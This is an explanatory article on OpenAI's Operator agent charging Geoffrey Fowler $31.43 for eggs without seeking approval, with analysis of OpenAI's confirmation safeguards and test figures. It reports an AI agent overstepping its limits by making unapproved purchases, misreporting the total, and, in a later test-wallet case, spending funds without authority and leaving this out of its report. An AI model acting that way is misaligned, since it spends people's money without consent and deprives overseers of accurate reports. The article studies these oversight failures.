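# OpenAI's Operator and the eggs it bought without asking, February 2025

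## What happened when Operator bought the eggs?

In February 2025 the American technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, a web-browsing AI system from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator bought a carton through the grocery delivery service Instacart and charged $31.43 to his credit card. Fowler had not told it to buy anything, and OpenAI had said that Operator would ask for approval before placing an order. Almost all public knowledge of the order comes from Fowler's Washington Post article, *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025).

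### An agent with its own browser

An agent here means an AI system that takes actions, such as clicking, typing and buying, towards a goal a user has set. An ordinary chatbot only answers in text. *Introducing Operator* (2025), by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes a looser description from the launch video, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said agents "can do work for you independently".

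OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a "research preview", an early version that the company expected to make mistakes and to change. Only ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States could use it, and that plan cost $200 a month. Subscribers typed a task into a chat window and could watch Operator carry it out in a browser that ran on remote computers.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the model underlying Operator took in the browser window as screenshots and responded with mouse and keyboard actions. OpenAI had trained it on the buttons, menus and text fields that people see, so it could use almost any site without a special connection to a shop's computer systems. It therefore had to read prices correctly off the screen, which mattered in two of Fowler's tests.

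Fowler used Operator to buy groceries, which was one of the uses OpenAI advertised. The launch announcement listed Instacart among the companies working with OpenAI on Operator and suggested that people save a prompt for restocking their groceries there. Instacart promoted the idea the same day in *Ordering Groceries With an AI Agent, Like OpenAI's Operator*, which gave the example of a customer who asks for a linguine and clams recipe and has the agent fill a cart with the ingredients.

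OpenAI had made two promises relevant to the egg purchase. Operator would ask the user to take over the browser when a site required a password or payment details, and it would not record what the user typed during that time. It should also ask for approval before "finalizing any significant action", and OpenAI's first example of such an action was submitting an order. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's written instructions to the model, which contained the same rule. The model was to seek final confirmation before submitting purchases, but not to stop to confirm when adding items to a cart.

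### From a search to a purchase

Fowler wrote in The Washington Post that he had asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have ...". He then gave it his address.

Operator needed to be logged in to his accounts with grocery delivery services to compare prices, so he provided the logins. His credit cards were saved in those accounts, so logging in also gave Operator the means to pay. He wrote that he did not think about this at the time. The saved cards probably also removed a safeguard, because Operator would have had a reason to hand the browser back to him if a site had asked for a card number.

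Operator first found a dozen eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator it could add more eggs to check the final price. Reaching the minimum would have taken four cartons, which cost $23.96 before any delivery charges. Operator didn't add more eggs and moved its search to Instacart.

Operator then stopped sending messages and clicked through the Instacart site, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him on his phone that he had just made a purchase on Instacart. He first worried that Operator might keep buying things. The order was completed less than ten minutes after his request, and a delivery worker brought the eggs to his door. Operator reported the purchase in its chat window only after making it.

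Fowler's message reads most naturally as a request for information, though the wording leaves a little room to take it as an instruction to buy. "I can have delivered" points towards a delivery, Fowler had given an address, and he had already allowed Operator to fill a cart on Mercato. An agent looking for the full price of a delivered item may also have to go as far as the checkout page, one click away from an order. But under OpenAI's rule, Operator should have asked for approval before placing the order even if Fowler had typed "order me a dozen eggs".

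### The bill

Fowler listed every charge. The descriptions in the table follow the fee rules that Instacart published for its customers.

| Charge | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| One dozen large white eggs | $13.19 | The goods |
| Delivery fee | $7.99 | Delivery; varies with the shop, the time slot and the size of the order |
| Service fees | $4.00 | Instacart's running costs, such as insurance and customer support |
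| Tip | $3.00 | The worker who shops for and delivers the order |
| Priority fee | $3.00 | A faster delivery slot, of 60 minutes or less |
| Bag fee | $0.25 | A local or retailer's charge |
| **Total** | **$31.43** | |

The extras come to $18.24, or 58% of the total. Some were hard to avoid when ordering a single carton through Instacart, but the priority fee was avoidable because Instacart charged it only to customers who chose a priority slot at checkout. Fowler had asked for the cheapest eggs and had not mentioned speed. He could not explain why Operator had bought this carton, and his article leaves open whether Operator selected the faster slot and the tip or accepted settings already on the page. Without the priority fee and tip, the bill would have been $25.43. The order was therefore a poor response to his request, even apart from the missing approval. Operator did decline a paid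 Instacart membership.

Operator also told Fowler that the order had cost $19.68, which was $11.75 too low. Fowler guessed that Instacart's checkout screen had obscured some of the fees. That would explain why the figure was low, but not why it was $19.68, because no combination of the listed charges adds up to that amount. Operator may have misread a number, or the screen may have shown an estimate that later changed.

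A later FTC case gives some support to the idea that Instacart's fees were hard to see. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Instacart advertised "free delivery" while charging a mandatory service fee that it did not clearly disclose. In December 2025 Instacart agreed to pay $60 million to settle the case, which also covered its membership scheme and refunds, but denied any wrongdoing, according to Insurance Journal's *Instacart to Pay $60 Million in FTC Consumer Protection Case* (2025). The allegations concern what Instacart told its human customers in general, so they cannot establish what was on the screen when Operator placed this order.

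If the safeguard had worked and Operator had paused for approval but quoted the wrong total of $19.68, Fowler would have based his decision on a price well below what he was going to pay.

### How expensive were the eggs?

Eggs were unusually expensive that winter. Bird flu had forced American farmers to slaughter more than 166 million birds, most of them laying hens, as Anderson reported in *Egg prices continue to hit records as Easter and Passover approach* (2025). The average price of a dozen large Grade A eggs reached a record $4.95 in January 2025 and another record, $5.90, in February, according to the US Department of Labor's *Consumer Price Index Average Price Data*. Operator's carton cost $13.19, more than twice the February average, and fees brought Fowler's total to over five times that average.

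If anything the comparison flatters the purchase, because the official average includes organic and free-range eggs, as the notes to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average Price* series explain, and Fowler's were not organic. (The same series had fallen to $2.32 by October 2026, so the sums involved look stranger now than they did then.)

A national average may still be the wrong comparison for Fowler. He had worked from San Francisco since 2009, according to *Washington Post tech columnist Fowler among the layoffs* (Roush, 2026), and eggs cost more in California than in most of the country. On 7 February 2025 the US Department of Agriculture's weekly *Egg Markets Overview* gave a California wholesale benchmark of $9.11 a dozen for large eggs in cartons, to which shops add their own margin. If Operator was searching in San Francisco, $13.19 was a high price but perhaps not an extreme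 one, and the $5.99 carton on Mercato was unusually cheap. It is safer to compare the purchase, as Fowler did, with the eggs Operator had already found for less than half the price.

### Fowler's other tests

The egg order was one of several tasks that Fowler gave Operator over about a week. Operator booked a restaurant table, made a meme and changed a privacy setting on Facebook. But it got a date wrong on a calendar, found little of use when researching on the web, and failed to negotiate with a live customer service agent.

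Apart from the eggs, the test Fowler described most fully concerned his Comcast internet bill. He asked Operator to go into his account and "see if you can find me a less-expensive plan". After 30 seconds it stopped and asked him to log in, which he did by taking over the browser. About two minutes later it reported a plan for $13 a month. Fowler was paying $68, and the new price looked too good, so he checked the browser window. Operator had missed a minus sign, and the plan actually cost $13 less than his current one.

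Fowler then asked for the full price with taxes and fees. This time Operator gave the right total, and it also found in the small print that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period. After that increase, the new plan would have cost about $3 a month more than the old one, and Fowler judged it a bad deal.

In both requests, Fowler asked Operator to find something cheaper and gave it access to an account through which he could spend money. Operator reported what it found on Comcast and left the decision to him, but it bought the eggs on Instacart without asking. It also gave him a wrong price both times. He caught the Comcast error before anything had happened that he would need to undo, because he was looking at the browser window and doubted the number. He was away from his desk for the Instacart error. OpenAI told him that it was working on Operator's "perception", its ability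 to read what is on the screen, but better perception alone would not have stopped the egg order, since an agent can read a price correctly and still fail to ask before buying.

### How good is the evidence?

The account comes from one user, Fowler. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists only his article as a source in its entry, *OpenAI's Operator Agent Reportedly Executed Unauthorized $31.43 Transaction Despite Safety Protocol*. The entry dates the incident to 7 February 2025, but Fowler gave no day for the order, so it may have happened somewhat earlier.

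He was also not watching when Operator bought the eggs. He wrote that he could reconstruct "some" of the events afterwards, and neither he nor OpenAI has published a log of the session. A log would show which pages Operator saw, what it did on the checkout page, and whether it produced a request for approval that failed to appear. Without one, nobody outside OpenAI can say why the order went through.

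The central facts are nonetheless fairly well supported. Fowler got a card alert, a carton of eggs arrived on his doorstep, and the itemised charges add up to the cent. Most importantly, OpenAI did not dispute the story and told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. OpenAI had good reason to point to a missed prompt or a careless instruction if it could find one.

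The evidence shows that Operator completed a purchase without asking. Fowler's interpretation, that the AI "went rogue" and "actively broke out" of its guardrails, is less certain. A model that failed to ask would have left the same evidence as one that recognized a barrier and worked around it. The incident database lists the case as unintentional, under a lack of capability or robustness. A machine assigned that label, so it is weak evidence, but it fits what Fowler observed at least as well as "rogue" does.

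Reports from other testers suggest that Operator often did ask before buying. A Bloomberg journalist got ice cream delivered through Operator, but only after giving it some "guidance and permission", according to the technology site Futurism. The reviewer in *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?*, written for AARP, an American organisation for older people, used Operator to shop for a laptop, flights and groceries, and each time it stopped short of paying. The AARP tests are a weak comparison with Fowler's purchase, though. His card was already available to Operator, while the AARP reviewer never supplied login credentials or payment details for the laptop and the flights, so Operator could not have completed those purchases whether it asked or not.

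Fowler's article does not report whether he tried to cancel the order, or whether Instacart, OpenAI or his card company refunded the $31.43.

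## What was supposed to stop the purchase, and how reliable was it?

OpenAI had anticipated bad purchases before it released Operator. On launch day it published the *Operator System Card* (2025), a developer's report on a model's risks, safeguards and test results. The card gives the example of a user who asks for new shoes and an agent that searches for them, goes to the checkout page and buys the wrong pair. To address such risks, OpenAI set a policy "requiring safeguards for risky actions like completing a purchase", which covered Fowler's egg order.

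### How Operator chose its next click

Operator worked in a loop. It took a screenshot, reasoned in text about what to do next, acted, and took another screenshot to see the result. OpenAI had first used supervised learning, in which a model imitates examples, to teach the underlying model to read screens and click accurately. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, to teach the model to plan, correct its own errors and cope with unexpected pages.

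OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), a companion article about the model, describes a loop that runs until the model "decides that the task is completed or user input is needed". So the model that did the shopping also decided when to stop and ask. Clicking the button that places an order was the same kind of output as clicking a search result, and Operator had to recognise the difference to pause before the order but not the search result.

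Operator was able to reach a checkout. OpenAI tested whether the model could acquire resources for itself by having it work through the payment steps on a website that rents out computing power. Operator succeeded in 60% of runs, and in 80% when the testers gave it more detailed instructions.

OpenAI's policy separated tasks, which are the user's goals, from actions, which are the steps the model takes towards them. The company sorted both by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Shopping was an acceptable task, but one of its actions, completing the purchase, required the user's approval. Buying or selling stocks was too risky to allow. A wrong grocery order is a minor harm by these standards, though fast delivery leaves little time to undo it.

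### Which safeguards could have stopped the order?

Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation, meaning the user's approval, before completing an action like this one. OpenAI trained the model to ask and repeated the rule in the written instructions that Willison reproduced. Confirmation was still only a trained safeguard, because both measures relied on the model to follow the rule, and it could fail to. An enforced safeguard would have blocked the payment until Fowler approved it, whatever the model did. OpenAI described no such block for purchases, and this one went through without Fowler's approval.

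A prompt that OpenAI used in a benchmark suggests that a user's wording could stop the model from asking permission. The testers told the model that it had "full authority to execute any action without my permission" and that it should not ask, because nobody would be watching. They probably added this because the model's questions had interrupted tests. Fowler gave Operator no such authority, but the prompt shows that OpenAI itself expected a user's message to influence whether the model asked.

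The second possible barrier was takeover, the step in which the user types passwords and payment details. In ordinary shopping, it also gave the user a chance to stop a purchase. Every's *We Tried OpenAI's New Agent* (2025) reports that Operator would reach a checkout page and then return to the reviewers for payment details. Rachel Metz of Bloomberg, whose ice cream order Futurism described, had to both supply her payment information and approve the purchase, so she had two chances to refuse it.

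Fowler's saved cards removed one of those chances. Every also noted that a user could log in once and let Operator act inside the account "without bothering you again". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, OpenAI had barred Operator from using the browser's autocomplete to fill in payment details, but that rule did not affect cards stored with the grocery services. Once Fowler had logged in, the confirmation was probably the only safeguard left.

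Watch mode, which paused Operator on certain sensitive sites when the user became inactive or left the page, might have helped if it had applied. Operator carried on after Fowler walked away from his computer, so watch mode was probably not active on Instacart. This is an inference, because OpenAI gave email and financial services as examples of sensitive sites but did not publish a full list. The feature may also have been on but failed to register his absence. The examples suggest that OpenAI chose the sites by type of business. A grocery site would not look sensitive on that basis, even though an agent can spend money there.

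Operator's refusals would not have stopped the order, because buying groceries was one of its advertised uses. OpenAI had trained Operator to decline banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, such as deciding on a job application, and reported that it refused 94% of the time on a set of artificially generated examples. Its written instructions also ruled out alcohol, cigarettes and weapons.

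A separate monitoring model could also pause Operator if it detected text planted on a web page to hijack the agent, but Fowler reported no such text.

### What OpenAI had measured

OpenAI had tested how often Operator made mistakes and how often it asked before acting. For the mistakes, OpenAI gave the model 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, including purchases and email management, with the safeguards removed. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

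- an email to the wrong recipient
- two bulk removals of email labels
- a medication reminder with the wrong date
- a wrong item in a food delivery order

The last of these is close to what happened to Fowler, though he did not want the order at all. Five serious errors in a sample of 100 are consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 11%, and one bad food order is far too little evidence to estimate how often Operator made mistakes when shopping. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, so it is unclear whether any of them asked only for a price, as Fowler's did.

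OpenAI tested whether the model asked for confirmation on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. The model's average confirmation recall, the share of cases needing a confirmation in which it asked for one, was 92%. If every task counted equally, it failed to ask in about 49 of them.

OpenAI also reported that confirmations cut the risk from model mistakes by approximately 90%, but did not explain how it got that number. The figure is close to the recall, and the two would match if users caught nearly every mistake when Operator asked for confirmation. That assumption is optimistic, because users can only catch mistakes they can see in the confirmation request, and Operator misreported the price of Fowler's eggs.

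The estimate may also be optimistic because it assumes that mistakes and missed confirmations are unrelated. Under that assumption, five serious errors per 100 tasks would shrink to 0.4, because the model would fail to ask in only 8% of them. But an agent that has lost track of what it is doing on a checkout page is both more likely to do the wrong thing and less likely to realise that it should ask.

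A recall of 92% sounds high for one action and less so for a week of errands. Suppose that an agent misses each needed confirmation 8% of the time, and that each miss is independent of the others. The chance that it asks every time in nine such actions is 0.92 multiplied by itself nine times, or about 47%. The chance of at least one miss is therefore:

1 − 0.92⁹ ≈ 53%

This calculation is only an illustration, because 92% was an average over 20 categories and OpenAI gave no separate figure for purchases. Operator would have the same average if it scored 100% in eighteen categories and 20% in two, and purchases could be in either group. When OpenAI (2025) replaced the model that May, it noted that Operator "now" asked in every financial transaction in the test set, which suggests that the January model had missed some.

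The misses are probably not independent either. If they came mostly from a few confusing checkout pages, customers of those shops would run into the problem repeatedly, while other users would never see it. With an 8% miss rate on each action, the chance of at least one miss in nine actions could be anywhere from 8% to 72%, depending on how the misses cluster. Most misses would do no harm, since the agent would usually be doing what the user wanted.

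The test probably resembled Fowler's session only in part. Its tasks came from categories of risky action, so most of them presumably asked the model to do something risky, such as send an email or buy a product, whereas Fowler asked for information. A model could score well at asking before purchases it had been told to make and still be unreliable at asking before a purchase nobody had requested.

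### Two failures in one order

Operator made two errors when it turned a search into a purchase and did not ask before paying. Avoiding either one would have saved Fowler $31.43, assuming he would have declined the eggs if asked. The distinction matters because an explanation of the first error may not explain the second.

Operator may have read the request as an order, since Fowler's wording left a little room for that. OpenAI had found that the model was generally sensitive to phrasing. In a search for a London concert hall, it succeeded in eight of ten attempts with one version of the prompt and three of ten with a vaguer one. But misreading the request would explain only the first failure, because the rule also covered purchases the user had requested. Both failures would be explained only if Operator had treated Fowler's permission to fill a cart on Mercato as permission to pay.

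Alternatively, Operator may not have realized that the last button would place the order. Its search for a full price may have led it into the checkout, and OpenAI's instructions told it not to ask about "intermediate steps". If it mistook the last click for another intermediate step, it could have bought the eggs while still trying to price them. That one mistake would explain both failures, and Operator did misread screens elsewhere in Fowler's tests, but no published evidence shows that it made this mistake here.

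The third possibility is that Operator recognized it was placing an order but failed to ask first, as happened in some of OpenAI's own test cases. That would explain the missing question but not why it was buying eggs at all. A software fault could also have kept a question from reaching Fowler's screen, although Operator would then have had to place the order without an answer.

OpenAI did not publish a cause. It told The Washington Post that it was examining "why Operator occasionally doesn't send confirmations". The word "occasionally" implies that it knew of other cases. OpenAI also mentioned better detection of "ambiguous scenarios where the model should default to asking for user input", which suggests somewhat more strongly that Operator misread the request than that it misjudged a button. This is weak evidence, since a company might promise that improvement after any incident of this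 kind.

### The complaint that Operator asked too much

Most early reviewers had the opposite problem, with Operator asking for their input too often. An early user quoted in TweakTown's *AI Agents like OpenAI's 'Operator' have a long way to go* said Operator asked so many follow-up questions "that it negated any time saved". Sherwood News expected people to spend longer "babysitting" the agent than doing the task themselves. Futurism argued that the need for approval undercut the idea of an agent acting on someone's behalf, but it also quoted a Reddit user who was annoyed that Operator "didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to".

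Operator sometimes asked for approval unnecessarily. In Scrunch's *ChatGPT launches Operator web browser agent* (2025), the engineer Robert MacCloy described asking Operator to find a product for his car. It stopped to ask for approval before pressing a large red "Continue" button on the shop's search form, although the button only moved the search along. MacCloy suspected that the button's design had caused the pause.

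If a developer makes a model more likely to ask for confirmation, it will miss fewer dangerous actions but interrupt more harmless ones. OpenAI reported both kinds of error for the monitor that looked for hostile web pages. The monitor caught 99% of attacks in a test set of 77 and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. For confirmations, OpenAI reported 92% recall but no rate of needless questions, so nobody outside the company could tell how often Operator interrupted harmless actions to reach that figure.

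Needless questions can also make the necessary ones less useful. Mowshowitz recommended checking the basket before an AI agent pays for groceries, but he predicted that people would stop doing so. After five correct orders they might only glance at the total, and by the eleventh or twentieth they would not look at all. A reader replied that checking a finished basket was harder than filling it, because every item and quantity needed attention at once. If they are right, a model that asks every time can still buy the wrong things with the user's approval.

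However, the trade-off is weaker for purchases than these complaints suggest. Much of the irritation was about logins, clarifications and stops in the middle of a task, which OpenAI could have reduced while still having Operator ask before payment. Answering that question takes a few seconds, once per order. Operator would also have made fewer errors of both kinds if it had been better at recognizing which clicks matter. It stopped MacCloy's task at a button that did nothing irreversible, but didn't stop before clicking the one that charged Fowler's card.

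## How did OpenAI respond, and did its later agents ask more reliably?

OpenAI answered Fowler with a short statement, which the NZ Herald reprinted with his article. OpenAI admitted that Operator "occasionally" failed to ask, and promised better detection of ambiguous requests and stricter confirmation requirements. It said it had already begun this work.

OpenAI did not say why Operator had failed to ask, how often "occasionally" was, or when the fix would be ready. "Stricter confirmation requirements" could mean more training, firmer written instructions or a block outside the model. Only the block would have been a different kind of safeguard from the one that had failed. The closest thing to a public follow-up is the test scores OpenAI published with its next two agents.

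### The scores in May and July 2025

On 23 May 2025, about three months after the egg order, OpenAI replaced Operator's original model, a version of GPT-4o, with a version of its newer reasoning model, o3. It gave the new model extra safety training for computer use, including examples meant to teach it when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. OpenAI then reran its January test of 607 risky tasks. The o3 version asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases that needed it, compared with 92% for the old model, and it asked for confirmation on every financial transaction in the test. Outside developers' tools built on Operator's technology stayed on the old model.

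The gain of two percentage points is small. On 607 tasks, it would reduce missed confirmations from about 49 to about 36. If the two runs were independent samples, the margin of error on the difference would be about three points either way, so chance could explain the gain. Comparing the models task by task would be more precise, but OpenAI did not publish task-level results.

The o3 version also made fewer needless refusals. In OpenAI's tests of harmful tasks, the rate fell from 30% to 13%. Needless questions had annoyed many of Operator's early reviewers, but OpenAI again gave no rate for them.

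OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. It combined Operator's browser with deep research, a ChatGPT feature that writes long reports from online sources. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) included "plan and buy ingredients to make Japanese breakfast for four" among its suggested requests. OpenAI had trained the agent, like Operator, to ask before making a purchase. It offered the agent to Plus and Team subscribers as well as Pro, and acknowledged that the wider audience and extra tools raised the overall risk.

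OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) put the new agent's confirmation recall at 91.0%. It also gave new figures for both versions of Operator, and they differ from the earlier ones:

| Model | Recall published by May 2025 | Recall published in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, GPT-4o version | 92% | 90.8% |
| Operator, o3 version | 94% | 92.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | Not yet released | 91.0% |

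Both Operators scored lower in July than in May. OpenAI did not explain the difference, but it had probably changed the test or the grading, or run the test again and got slightly different results. Scores from the two columns therefore cannot be compared, and it would be misleading to read May's 94% and July's 91.0% as a three-point drop in recall. The July column shows almost no progress on this measure, with the agent about one point behind the o3 version and 0.2 points ahead of the model that bought Fowler's eggs.

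OpenAI wrote that 91.0% was an underestimate because of limitations in the test, and that "a large fraction of the failures are false negatives", meaning the grading recorded a failure when the agent had behaved correctly. OpenAI did not say how large the fraction was, but if it was half, the agent's real recall would be 95.5%. The same problem may have lowered the Operators' scores, so the remark doesn't show that the newest model was better, and it is a reason to distrust small differences between the models.

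In July OpenAI also listed missed confirmations as a separate risk, which it had not done in May. It named user confirmations and watch mode as protections against that risk. User confirmations don't help when the model has failed to ask. OpenAI's examples for watch mode were still email and bank accounts, so on a grocery site a missed confirmation could still lead straight to an order.

ChatGPT agent did worse than its predecessors on another financial test. OpenAI wanted it to refuse high-stakes tasks such as transferring money between accounts, and it refused 89% of the time. The two versions of Operator refused 92% and 98% of the time.

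### What does 100% on financial transactions show?

The perfect scores on financial transactions are the best evidence that OpenAI fixed the problem Fowler found. The strength of that evidence depends on how many transactions the test included.

Suppose that an agent fails to ask before a purchase with probability *p*, and that each trial is independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

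(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A perfect score on 50 transactions is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%, and a perfect score on 300 with a rate of up to 1%. Over nine purchases, a 6% failure rate would give a 43% chance of at least one order without approval, and a 1% rate would give a chance of about 9%.

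OpenAI did not publish how many transactions either test included. If transactions made up one category of average size in the May test, or about 30 tasks, the result would only rule out failure rates above roughly 10%.

The July test may have been larger. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before 99.9% of high-stakes communications. With a single failure, the score would round to 99.9% only if there were at least 667 trials. A perfect score on as many transactions would put the upper bound on the failure rate below 0.5%. But OpenAI may have reached such a total by running a few scenarios many times. That would show that the agent was consistent in those scenarios, but it would be much weaker evidence of how the agent would behave on an unfamiliar checkout page.

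OpenAI also did not say whether any of the tests began with a request only to search, as Fowler's did. If none did, even a perfect score would not show how the agents handled a purchase that nobody had requested.

Based on these scores, the later models probably asked before purchases more often than the original Operator, which had apparently failed to ask before some purchases in testing. The scores do not measure how often the later models failed to ask in ordinary use, and OpenAI published no figures from real sessions.

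### From Operator to a buy button

OpenAI announced Operator's closure on the day it launched ChatGPT agent, saying the preview site would stay up for "a few more weeks". That suggests Operator closed in about August 2025, after little more than half a year. ChatGPT agent is no longer available either. By September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page directed users to ChatGPT Work, a mode for longer tasks with a "cloud browser" that runs on a remote computer, as Operator's did.

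In September 2025 OpenAI also launched Instant Checkout, which let people in the United States buy from Etsy sellers inside a ChatGPT conversation. ChatGPT suggested products, and a user who wanted one tapped "Buy" and confirmed the order, shipping and payment details, according to The Mobile Indian's *OpenAI announces Instant Checkout in ChatGPT*. The model could still recommend a poor or overpriced product, but the user had to place the order, so the system did not rely on an agent asking first.

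Instant Checkout lasted about six months. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed in March 2026 that the company was pausing it, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* described checkout run by ChatGPT itself as "now gone". The reasons appear to have been commercial. Shopify's president told investors that only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, and Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) reported that fewer than 1% of shoppers who saw the buy button completed a purchase, compared with an industry average of 3–4%.

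The Instacart app in ChatGPT outlasted it. *ChatGPT Gets a Grocery Aisle* (Abdullahi, 2025) reported its launch on 9 December 2025, ten months after Operator bought eggs from the same company. The app finds items at local shops and fills what OpenAI calls a "ready-to-review cart", then the user checks out and pays. According to Shopifreaks, Instacart was the only company offering direct checkout in a ChatGPT app in March 2026.

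A request like Fowler's would stop at a full cart in this app. The search would also be narrower than the one he asked for, because he wanted the cheapest eggs from any delivery service, and the $5.99 carton was on Mercato. Comparing rival shops is one of the main reasons to use an agent that can browse the whole web.

### What do OpenAI's current agents ask before spending?

The cloud browser is the closest successor to Operator. OpenAI first limited it to public websites that required no sign-in or payment, according to the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. By November OpenAI had lifted that restriction, and the browser can now work inside a user's accounts. It asks for confirmation in the chat before actions that are hard to reverse or that commit the user financially, such as making a payment.

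By default, ChatGPT asks before visiting a new site. Users can instead let it approve sites that seem safe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Neither browser setting removes the separate approval for a payment.

Some of the conditions behind the egg order remain. A login lasts until it expires or the user clears it, so the browser can return to a shopping account without the user entering the password again, and that account may have a saved card. The browser also keeps working after the user closes the computer. OpenAI says the system is "designed to request confirmation", but that wording leaves unclear whether anything outside the model would block a payment if the model did not request it.

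Users have more freedom to reduce approvals in connected apps, the outside services they link to ChatGPT. They can approve an action once, allow future low-risk actions, or in some cases choose "Always allow", which stops repeated prompts for supported actions on a personal account. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* says "Always allow" is not available for actions that need additional safety review. Payments would be an obvious candidate for this exclusion, but the general rule does not name them. Agents that businesses build for their staff ask for approval by default before any action that changes something in a connected system. The agent's builder can change this default, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*.

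OpenAI launched Dots, its newest personal agents, on 29 September 2026 (Bonifacic, *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, 2026). It then gave them a payment system, ChatGPT Wallet, for Pro subscribers in the United States. On 2 December, it opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month (Bonifacic, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, 2026).

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, described how a purchase works:

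1. The user adds a card to the wallet once.
2. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card.
3. The user approves the purchase with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan.
4. The payment network then issues a token, a substitute card number that the dot can use to pay. The dot never sees the real card details.

This safeguard is enforced, because a dot that failed to ask, or did not recognise that it was placing an order, would have no token to pay with. If Operator had worked this way, Fowler would have received a request for approval on his phone instead of a card alert, though he would still have needed an accurate total on the screen.

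The protection covers purchases made through Wallet. If an agent is signed in to a shop that already holds the user's card, as Operator was, it may not need a token, and the user again relies on the agent to ask. OpenAI also expects to require approval for every purchase only temporarily. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reported that the company eventually wants users to delegate purchases to their dots. According to Constantin, they would do so within limits on spending, categories or time periods. A limit of $50 a week on groceries would have allowed the $31.43 egg order.

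### The test-wallet case

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had spent cryptocurrency without permission. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reported that an internal research model, asked in June to get a trading app running on a test network, paid the fees from a wallet it had no authority to use. The tokens had little real-world value, but the model's logs show that it considered whether it had permission and went ahead anyway. It left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI only found out during an audit in September. Operator, by contrast, was a consumer product using its own user's card. It reported the egg purchase to him, though with the wrong total, and no public log shows that it considered whether it was allowed to buy.

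## What does the case teach about overseeing agents that can spend money?

Fowler wrote that Operator "went rogue", while OpenAI called the purchase a mistake. The two descriptions suggest different remedies. More training may help an agent that misreads a request or a button, but if an agent knows it needs approval and works around the rule, making it more capable could make it more dangerous. Both readings appear on the AI Incident Database's page for the case, where the summary says that Operator "reportedly bypassed" the safeguard but a machine-assigned label classifies the failure as unintentional.

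"Mistake" fits the evidence better than "rogue", which is a closer match for the model in the test-wallet case. The label matters less to a user setting up an agent than to the developer, since under either label the payment went through because nothing outside the model blocked it.

### A boundary violation

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified the egg order without having to decide what Operator knew or intended. They searched two public catalogues of AI incidents and kept the 695 cases in which a real agent failed in its dealings with people. They sorted these into 12 failure modes, which they had developed from the incidents and revised over more than sixteen rounds. One incident could belong to several modes.

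Researchers used the egg order as an example of a "boundary violation", in which an agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated. This was the most common type of failure, with 261 incidents. In 170 of them, the agent had low autonomy, meaning a person was involved at each step. In one of these, an image tool lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. The other 91, including the egg order, involved high autonomy, where the agent took the lead and the user delegated, approved or observed.

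Boundary violations made up about 38% of the incidents at both levels of autonomy. Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe what people reported publicly and cannot show how often agents fail in use, so the similar shares don't mean that violations are equally likely at both levels. An unwanted purchase is more likely to enter a database if a columnist writes about it than if the buyer quietly returns it. The study also doesn't independently confirm the egg order, since its account goes back to Fowler's.

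Its main argument is that what a user can see, stop and undo depends on how a company deploys an agent, not on the model alone. If Operator had only been able to report, the same request would have produced a list of eggs. But a report-only agent is hard to build on an ordinary shopping site, where the login that shows the prices can also place the order.

### How an approval step can fail

An approval step is the obvious remedy for an agent that does too much. Wang and colleagues describe four ways in which it can fail:

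- The agent skips it.
- It is absent for the one operation that matters. A financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after a deceptive request, with no approval step between the request and the export.
- The agent inherits the authority of the person who was supposed to be checked. Amazon's coding agent Kiro worked with an engineer's elevated access, got past a rule requiring two people to sign off, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.
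- It becomes a rubber stamp, because people stop examining what they approve.

The egg order belongs under "skipped", because OpenAI had a rule for this action and Operator did not follow it. It arguably also belongs under "absent", since the rule was only a trained safeguard. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that an agent weighs a prohibition typed into its prompt against its other instructions and can override it.

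A second egg story, from November 2026, may be an example of rubber-stamping. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reported that an AI agent had left the investor Matt Smith with 72 eggs. Smith had given it a photo of his shopping list, which did not mention eggs. According to the headline, the agent ordered them, but in the screenshot Smith posted, the agent wrote that it had put four cartons of 18 "in the cart you checked out". If so, Smith placed the order himself and missed the eggs.

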